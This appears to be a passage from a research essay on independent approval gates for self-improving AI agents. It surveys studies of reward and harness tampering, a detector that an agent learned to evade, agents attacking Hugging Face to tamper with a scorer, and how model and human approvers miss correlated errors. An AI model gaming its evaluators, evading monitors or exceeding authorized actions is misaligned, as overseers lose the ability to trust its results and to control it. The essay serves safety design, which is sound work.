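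Everitt and colleagues prefer removing the incentive to tamper because they don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable. This objection applies to an authorization gate, which is largely a form of isolation. But their proofs assume an agent that plans to maximize an explicit reward function, and a language model in a harness fits that description only loosely. Isolation is probably still the better starting point, because a company using a coding agent can check who has write access to the fixtures but can't verify what the model is trying to maximize.

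### Approval for an action the agent doesn't take

An agent can also learn from feedback that does not reward it for tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on approval. A supervisor scores an action, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected score. The usual method scores the action the agent has just taken, so if that action also corrupted the score, training makes it more common.

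*Decoupled approval* separates the action from the question. Each training step in state s works as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy π, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
2. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. It receives a score for k, d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where δ is the supervisor's true approval and c is any corruption present in the new state.
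4. It updates the policy's parameters θ by α × d × ∇ log π(k | s), where α sets the size of the update. The higher the score, the more the update favors k.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. Working should score 1 and tampering should score 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. Under the usual method, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, half of all scores contain the extra 10, whichever action is being scored. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, so training favors working by the correct amount. Uesato and colleagues prove in general that such corruption cancels out of the expected update.

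The proof requires that tampering raise all scores equally. If tampering added 10 only to questions about tampering, those questions would average 5 and questions about work would average 1, so the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The test of the method used a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change its score by moving them. The table gives results for one task. Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard training algorithms.

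| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
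| Feedback that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline in which an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. Decoupled policy gradients disturbed them no more often. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, because agents trained on approval don't plan ahead for opportunities to tamper. Without decoupling, they left distant blocks alone but used any that lay on their way.

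On an earlier agent, the detector missed no episode that involved tampering. Uesato and colleagues then penalized a new agent whenever the detector fired, and the agent eventually learned a form of tampering that the detector didn't recognize. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A guard's record against past proposals may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do against an agent that has trained on its decisions.

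These experiments used two training runs for most methods, about 100 million steps each, and a program in place of a human supervisor. They are evidence about incentives in a simple world and predate today's language-model agents. They still bear on authorization gates because Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it to a supervisor who scores each proposed action before the agent takes it, so the action can't corrupt its own score. With an authorization gate, the decision also comes before the change, so installing the test tool can't influence the decision to install it, although it can influence later ones.

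### An audit of five systems

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for signs of tampering in the published records of systems that had already run. They use *harness tampering* to mean a change that makes a system appear better without improving it, or that breaks a rule the results depend on. In their opening example, a mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it.

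They classify each case by where in the improvement process it occurs and which obligation it violates. The process has five roles: execution runs a version of the agent, evaluation scores it, selection decides which versions to keep, recording stores the results, and propagation carries material into later rounds. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented examples for the coding agent.

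| Obligation | What must hold | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | Counting a test as passed once the program starts |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened | Saving a fixed score instead of the measured one |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure | Repeating a failed evaluation until it passes |
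| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within what is permitted | Reading the held-out tests |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected items stay intact | Altering an approved fixture |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version and run | Giving a new version the score of an old one |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Leaving out the access-control tests |

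The category is broad enough that the test tool in the last example could count as tampering even if the agent left out those tests by mistake.

Nobody has verified which edits in the real records are tampering, so Wang and colleagues made test cases. They took recorded changes from three systems and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. Each pair has one edit that tampers and one harmless edit, in the same place and with the same apparent purpose. An auditor, usually another language model, receives the complete change and the earlier versions of the files. In the easier task (1,765 samples), it judges lines that someone has pointed out. In the harder task (1,801 samples), it has to find the tampering itself.

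| Auditor | Correct on marked lines | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best auditor on the marked lines. The specially trained Qwen model found nearly as much tampering, but it also flagged most of the harmless edits, so a guard built on it would block almost every edit. A simple classifier that looks only at words got 56.2% of the marked lines right, which is some evidence that the strong auditors weren't just recognizing Sol's vocabulary.

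Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real records, mainly because a full run of the harder task cost $7.90 with Luna and $244 with Sol. They used it to audit four systems that improve their own agents, and an automated research system, ScientistOne, which edits its workspaces and shared settings but doesn't evolve its own harness. One of the four is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. In DGM, a coding agent reads the logs of its own evaluation, proposes a feature, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks.

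| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | Agents and parts of the improvement process | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | A coding agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Workspaces and shared settings | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
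| AFlow | Workflows | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column shows the average number of findings per run that entered anywhere in the best agent's line of ancestors. The ADAS records don't show which agent came from which. HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80 to 100 iterations, and some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents. This persistence is probably the most important result for a gate, and it fits the earlier argument that approving a change is riskier than approving a single action.

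The findings in the winning agents' ancestries don't show that tampering helped those agents win. HyperAgents had nearly one finding per iteration, so an agent with five or six ancestors would have about five findings in its ancestry even if the findings had no effect on selection. Showing an advantage would require comparing the winners with losing agents that had equally long ancestries.

### How many of the findings are correct?

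Luna missed about a quarter of the planted tampering, so the real rates could be higher than the table suggests. They could also be much lower. Luna's false-positive rate of 6.3% applies to each harmless planted edit, while the table counts whole iterations, and one iteration can contain many edits. If a change contains m harmless edits that are as easy to mistake for tampering as the planted ones, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

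1 − (1 − 0.063)^m

This is about 48% for ten edits and 73% for twenty, and the second figure is almost exactly the rate for HyperAgents. Fifteen such edits per iteration would also produce HyperAgents' average of 0.94 findings without any tampering. Matching the average for ADAS would take about eighteen edits, and for AFlow only three. Some of the difference between systems may reflect how much code each one changes at a time.

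This calculation is pessimistic because the planted harmless edits were designed to closely resemble tampering. Ordinary edits, such as a clearer error message, should cause fewer false alarms. The roughly 770 findings are therefore unlikely to all be false, particularly since Wang and colleagues had identified real examples of tampering by hand before they planted any edits. They also inspected a sample of Luna's output by hand. But the published rates are based on Luna's raw counts, and correcting them would require reliable labels for a random sample of real edits.

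Luna and Sol also belong to the same model family. If both models are wrong in the same way about what counts as tampering, Luna will do better on Sol's planted edits than on real ones.

Even a correct finding doesn't show that the system meant to cheat, because the categories by design exclude the model's intent and whether the edit helped the agent. An agent that carelessly mislabels a result gets the same finding as one that falsifies it, so the audit can't test the theory of incentives. It also can't measure how much of a system's progress was spurious. Zhang and colleagues report that DGM improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also found that the features DGM invented helped with other models and benchmarks, which would be surprising if most of the gain came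 from corrupted scores.

A gate should block a harmful edit whatever the reason for it. Intent matters more for predicting what happens after the company closes one route for such edits. Careless mistakes on other routes should continue at about the same rate, but an agent trying to raise its score will look for another route, as the agent trained against the tampering detector in effect did.

The clearest recent evidence about motive comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could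 trick or tamper with it. This finding concerns a single incident and relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behavior, but it is still much stronger evidence of a motive than a suspicious line of code. It also fits the results of Qin and colleagues' benchmark, in which the small models rarely or never tampered with their grader on tasks they could solve honestly.

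### Evaluation and approval

Nearly all of this evidence concerns evaluation. "Approval" in Uesato and colleagues' experiments is a training signal, and the agent acts without waiting for it. The scorer in the Hugging Face incident graded agents but didn't authorize changes to them.

In the audit, evaluation accounts for 59% of the findings for HyperAgents and 38% for AFlow. Recording accounts for 30% for DGM, and execution is the most common role for ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%). The categories closest to approval are the selection role and the authorization obligation, and Wang and colleagues don't single out either as common in any system. The breakdown is approximate because Luna identified the correct role for 40.2% of the planted tampering, a little over half of what it found.

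Some learning systems have no opportunity to break an approval rule, so their compliance doesn't show that they would follow a rule they could break. In DGM, agents can't modify the process that maintains the archive of past agents and chooses which will produce the next generation. A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, and its benchmark score then affects how often the system picks it as a parent. Anything that inflates an agent's score will therefore still make the system favor it.

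*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an acceptance gate that passes a new harness if its modified code actually runs and its performance on held-out tasks doesn't fall. Evaluation and approval are nearly the same step in this kind of gate, so an agent that controls the test result also controls the approval, as in the evidence chain described earlier. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

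How much the evidence applies to the coding agent depends on what its guard reads. If the guard accepts the test tool whenever a report is marked "pass", evaluation tampering is the main threat to the gate, and the audit is good reason to protect the report and everything used to produce it. If a security engineer reads the code and runs her own tests on her own data, an altered report matters much less. The agent would then have to mislead her, obtain her credential or bypass the release service, and none of these studies measures how often a learning system tries to do that.

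## What makes an approver independent of the proposer?

A security engineer who reads the test tool's code and runs her own tests on her own data is independent of the coding agent in several ways. She has her own login, the agent can't edit her tests, she doesn't depend on its description of the tool, and she probably overlooks different things. A second copy of the agent's model could also have its own account and protected instructions, but it may overlook the same things the agent did. A company could call either of them an independent reviewer, so it is more useful to ask about six kinds of independence separately.

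| Kind of independence | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | Can the proposer approve in the guard's name? | Try to sign an approval with every account and key the agent can use |
| Write access | Can the proposer change what the guard runs or reads? | Run the closure search and check that only the proposal leads back to the agent |
| Information | Does the guard know anything the proposer didn't tell it? | Submit a tool with a false description and see whether the guard finds out |
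| Model lineage | Do the two share a base model, developer or training data? | Compare their origins, including whether either one trained on the other's output |
| Errors | Does the guard miss the same faults as the proposer? | Give both the same known bad changes and count the ones that both miss |
| Incentives and chain of command | Who gains from an approval, and who can overrule or replace the guard? | Look at what happened after the last few refusals |

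### Separate accounts and joint approval

The easiest kind of independence to arrange is a separate identity for the approver. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store for documents that AI agents consult, such as company policies. Each person or program has the role of Viewer, Editor or Reviewer for a document, a folder, a tag or the whole store. Under a separation-of-duties rule, a document's author can't also approve a version for agents to use. The same rule could apply to the coding agent's stored notes, which would stop it from approving its own note that failures in the payment tests are usually false alarms. But two accounts running the same model would satisfy this rule.

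Separate accounts for the proposer and approver also don't ensure that a change needs both of them. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each one. For the file deletion, the group has one member if the agent can act alone, and two if the agent needs a reviewer's approval and can't bypass it.

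Codex has one mode in which a person reviews risky requests and another in which a language model does. In both, the agent could bring about 318 of 599 outcomes alone and needed the reviewer for another 279. In a third mode, without review, it could bring about all 599 alone. Review by the model therefore made 279 outcomes require both the agent and the reviewer.

However, the reviewing model could also bring about 134 outcomes without the agent. These can't be among the 279, which need two participants, so they must be outcomes that the agent could already produce by itself. For those 134, the reviewer is a second component with the same power as the agent, not a check on it. Chen and colleagues call this *authority replication*, as opposed to *authority separation*, where both have to take part.

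A guard should be able to issue a decision and do nothing else. If the guard for the test tool also held the release service's credential, a mistake by the guard alone could install a bad tool. A diagram showing a reviewer next to an agent would look the same whether or not the guard held that credential.

Review in Gemini CLI came closer to this. In Gemini CLI's most permissive mode, the agent could produce nearly all of 552 possible outcomes alone. Adding a reviewing model kept all 552 possible but raised the average number of participants needed to produce an outcome from 1.013 to 1.993. The agent could still produce eleven outcomes alone because they were complete before the review.

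Chen and colleagues also found requests in Codex and OpenCode that escaped review because the agent could reach the same result by a route the review didn't check. Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the project, so the agent needed approval for them, but OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could make them without approval.

These counts measure what each system makes possible, not how often it happens. Every reviewer also counts as one full participant, however careless it is or however closely it resembles the agent, so a system could score very well and still have a guard that approves everything.

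### What the approver sees

An approver with its own account may still get all its information from the proposer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an approver designed to avoid part of this problem. It is a language model that decides whether the coding agent Claude Code may carry out an action. The approver receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent proposes to run. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, which keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it.

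Giving the approver this extra material made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Without it, though, if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

The approver missed 17% of 52 real cases of such overreach, though the sample is small and the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

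This approver was fairly independent in the information it used, but hardly independent in lineage, because it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it judged.

Withholding the agent's explanation protects the guard from persuasion, but the guard also needs its own evidence. It can't learn from the test tool's exact code that a developer has moved the access-control tests to another folder. To find that out, it has to inspect the repository or run the tool on past bugs that the agent didn't choose.

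### Two checkers that miss the same things

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad changes, and a bad change gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both have a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the general formula is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The pair lets through 5.5% of bad changes, more than five times the 1% that independent checkers would. Adding the second checker cuts misses by nearly half, but the company may have expected a cut of nine-tenths.

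The same calculation applies to a proposer and a guard. An honest agent doesn't submit a tool whose flaw it has noticed, so every bad tool it submits has a flaw it missed. If the guard misses 10% of bad changes in general and the correlation is 0.5, it misses 0.055/0.1 = 55% of the bad changes that the agent missed. A company that tests its guard on flaws planted by people may measure the 10% miss rate without discovering that the guard misses 55% of the bad changes the agent submits.

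The company can estimate the overlap by running both on the same set of known bad changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures overlap between two models as the share of cases that both get wrong with the same answer, out of all cases that at least one gets wrong. For the two checkers above, this is 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, if they are independent, and 0.055/0.145, or about 38%, if their correlation is 0.5. With 300 bad changes, the company should see about 3 joint misses in the independent case and about 16 in the correlated one, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

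The test becomes impractical when the checkers rarely miss bad changes. If each misses one in a thousand, two independent checkers would both miss one in a million, which is as hard to confirm as a one-in-a-million error rate for Qin and colleagues' verifier. Butler and Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires.

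### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers had a practical reason to care about this assumption. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result when the programs disagree. If the teams' errors are independent, a majority will rarely be wrong. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and some Swedish railway signals already used pairs of separately written programs.

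Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests.

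The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When the experimenters asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. The students' errors overlapped even though they worked separately, because they were all working on the same hard problem.

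Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, including models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

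At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different coding agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

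Majority voting still removed unusual errors, but it left most of the shared ones. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three that decided by majority failed on 131. Most of that difference comes from one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, and the worst 5% of single programs failed on 429 or more.

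*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three kinds of prompt. The table shows the benefit of voting among three programs as a share of what it would have been if their errors had been independent.

| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible benefit |
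|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% |

With five programs from one model, the share fell to 24%. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful. Even the strongest pair of models, at 0.97 reliability, did no better than the best single model, at 0.98.

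This is fairly good evidence against using a second copy of the coding agent's model as the approver. Telling that copy to act as a strict security reviewer might help a little, but varying the prompt made almost no difference to which programs failed. The evidence is indirect because these models wrote programs, and reviewing someone else's program may lead to different errors.

### Different models with the same misconceptions

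Buying the guard from another developer helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

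Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they had different developers and architectures. If this pattern continues, replacing both the agent and the guard with better models would reduce the number of errors but increase the share that both models make.

Knowing two models' lineage is a poor substitute for measuring how often they make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A company that compared only the developers' names would have judged the two models independent.

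The only mistake a guard can make about a bad change is to approve it. Whether two models choose the same wrong answer therefore matters less for a guard than it does on these leaderboards, and how often both are wrong about the same case matters most. But a guard that shares the proposer's misconception is more likely to accept the reasoning behind a bad tool.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own developer, because it marked shared errors as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar bias toward models that behave like the judge. The scores a judge gave correlated with the models' similarity to it (0.84 on average), and the relationship remained significant after controlling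 for accuracy.

Newer studies have found the same pattern in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

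A gate could use that minority by letting any one of the models block a change, which would catch every bad change that at least one of them noticed. But if each of 15 models independently objected to 5% of good changes, the gate would block 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%, of the good changes. A veto is more practical with two or three models.

A model's confidence may not reveal errors it shares with another model. In a small test on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence. There were too few shared errors for firm conclusions, but a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person might miss some errors of this kind.

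### A person with too many prompts

A person doesn't share a model's weights or training, so human review seems a natural way to reduce correlated errors. Many coding agents already ask developers for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%.

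A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of all requests. To find out whether reviewers are checking, someone has to include requests that they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while Auto mode's approver refused the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is a clear sign of fatigue, although testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

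The published counts also show how much the testers would have added to the model.

| | Model refused | Model approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The model alone let 116 dangerous commands through, and 110 would still have passed if the gate had required approval from both the model and the testers. If the testers had been equally likely to catch every dangerous command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught only 6. They did worse on the commands the model missed, perhaps because those commands looked less dangerous to everyone.

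These figures come from Anthropic, which sells auto mode, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. People may be more careful with their own production databases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Permission prompts are also an unusually bad setting for human judgment because they interrupt people dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval and 3% of its individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people examine larger, rarer decisions more carefully. A gate for lasting changes should interrupt people much less often than permission prompts do.

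*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a three-step approval routine in which fixed rules refuse clearly dangerous actions, approve clearly harmless ones, and leave the rest to a person. This saves the person's attention, but much then depends on which actions the rules treat as harmless. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

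People can also lose their independence by relying on a model's account of a change. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without enough checking *automation bias*. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) or to guide their review. This can help a reviewer navigate a large change. But if she reads in the summary that the test tool "selects all relevant tests" and approves the change without checking the selection rule, she will repeat any error in that claim.

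### More changes than people can read

Even attentive reviewers have limited time, and AI is increasing the amount of code they have to read. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as the share of pull requests written by AI rose to about 90%. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company kept up by sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, not by having people review faster.

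This didn't clearly lead to much more bad code. Reversed changes per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in pull requests per developer. But developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a missing access-control test can go unnoticed for a long time.

Public projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed roughly constant. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

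The decline was clearer among what the paper calls "fleet operators," apparently people who run many agents at once. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work probably most resembles that of a self-improving system, with many proposals and little time for each.

AI-written changes can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If the agent can produce twenty versions of the test tool in a day, the company should limit how many the agent may submit. Otherwise, the faster the agent works, the less carefully people can read each version.

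### Who can overrule the approver

A reviewer with time, skill and her own evidence can still face pressure to approve. Suppose the security engineer is reviewing the test tool, and the release manager, who writes her performance review, has promised faster tests by the end of the month. She can refuse the tool, but she risks a worse performance review if she does. The company can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the release team appoint her, and by requiring anyone who overrules her to sign the decision and give a reason.

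Past refusals are a better test of independence than the organization chart. If the release manager overruled the engineer's last five refusals, or asked someone else instead, the engineer was only giving advice. Pressure to approve can also change the whole process without anyone overruling a particular decision, as it did at the company that automated approval because its queue was growing.

A model has no career at stake, but a person still chooses how cautious it should be. The first stage of auto mode's approver blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreach. Adding a second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one blocks, cut blocked harmless actions to 0.4% but raised missed overreach to 17%. This may be the right choice for a product whose users would otherwise turn approval off. An authorization gate would be better if whoever chose its level of caution were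 responsible for bad approvals as well as delays.

### Four approvers compared

The table applies only if the company gives each approver its own account and credentials. Otherwise, none of the four is independent in any useful sense.

| | Person | Different model | Same model in a fresh context | Deterministic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and credentials | Separate if the agent can't use her open session | Separate with its own account | Separate with its own account | Separate with its own account |
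| Write access | Good, but the agent may be able to edit her tools | Good if its instructions and memory are read-only | Weaker, since retraining the agent may also change the guard | Good if its code and data are read-only |
| Information | Good if she inspects the change herself | Good if it gathers its own evidence | The same, and it doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning | Good, but only for what its author chose to measure |
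| Model lineage | Separate | Partly shared through similar training data | Identical | Separate, unless a model wrote it |
| Errors | Different, but frequent when she is tired or rushed | Often shared | Mostly shared | Different, but constant and open to learning by the agent |
| Incentives and chain of command | Exposed to deadlines and managers | Set by its developer and its operator | Probably the same training goals as the agent | None of its own, but its owner can weaken it |

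Giving the approver a fresh context helps because it excludes the agent's arguments for its own tool. The approver still shares any blind spots in the agent's weights. If the company uses one set of weights for both roles, a proposal to retrain the agent is also a proposal to change the approver, so the approver should use a frozen copy of the weights.

A deterministic check differs most from the agent in how it makes mistakes. Neither fatigue nor an eloquent explanation affects it. Huang and Zhou cite research in which models corrected their work more reliably with tool feedback than with self-criticism. But someone other than the agent has to write the check, or it may reproduce the agent's misunderstandings.

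For the test tool, the company can keep the earlier arrangement, in which a count of missed past bugs is followed by a review by a model that can block proposals but not approve them. This model should preferably come from another developer. The security engineer should see only the few proposals that pass both checks, and she should look at the code before reading the agent's explanation.

The company can also measure her reliability the way Anthropic measured its testers'. It could occasionally add a proposal it knows is bad to her queue, with the release service set to discard it whatever she decides. If she approves one of the first ten, there is little reason to worry, but if she approves six, she probably has too many proposals to read.

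## What outside approval do regulators and AI developers require for changes?

The security engineer can refuse the test tool, but the company hired her, pays her and can replace her. If the company sells software to hospitals, or trains models that could attack other people's computers, outsiders may want a refusal that the company can't overrule. To them, the whole company is the proposer, and its internal gate is part of what they must judge. Regulators can already refuse changes to medical devices in this way. Developers of the most capable AI models made several promises about outside review in the autumn of 2026, but almost none would let an outsider stop a change.

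### Medical devices in the United States

A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time it wants to modify a device significantly, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Software that retrains every month could therefore need a new submission every month. The FDA's alternative is a *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows a version from December 2024.

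According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. It should also assess what the changes will affect.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on CT scans and currently detects 96% of them. It plans to retrain the software for new scanner models and to release a version only if it detects at least 92% of strokes on 2,000 unfamiliar scans. Once the FDA has authorized this plan, the company can release a retrained version that detects 93%. A version that also flags tumors is outside the plan, so it needs a new submission. The plan doesn't allow a version that detects 91%, and the company can't lower the threshold to 90% on its own, because the FDA authorized the plan with a 92% threshold.

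In effect, the FDA approves the gate's rules, and the company's own staff test each version and decide whether it passed. The FDA should therefore judge a plan by the worst version it would allow, which in this example misses twice as many strokes as the current one. The plan's choice of comparison also matters, because Feng and colleagues' simulations showed that quality can decline when each version only has to match the last.

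The manufacturer pays a fee for the review, but it can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. After a *substantial modification*, the system needs a new assessment, under the wording of Article 43(4) in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. Article 3(23) of the Act, whose text is on ETO AGORA, defines the term roughly as follows:

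substantial = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

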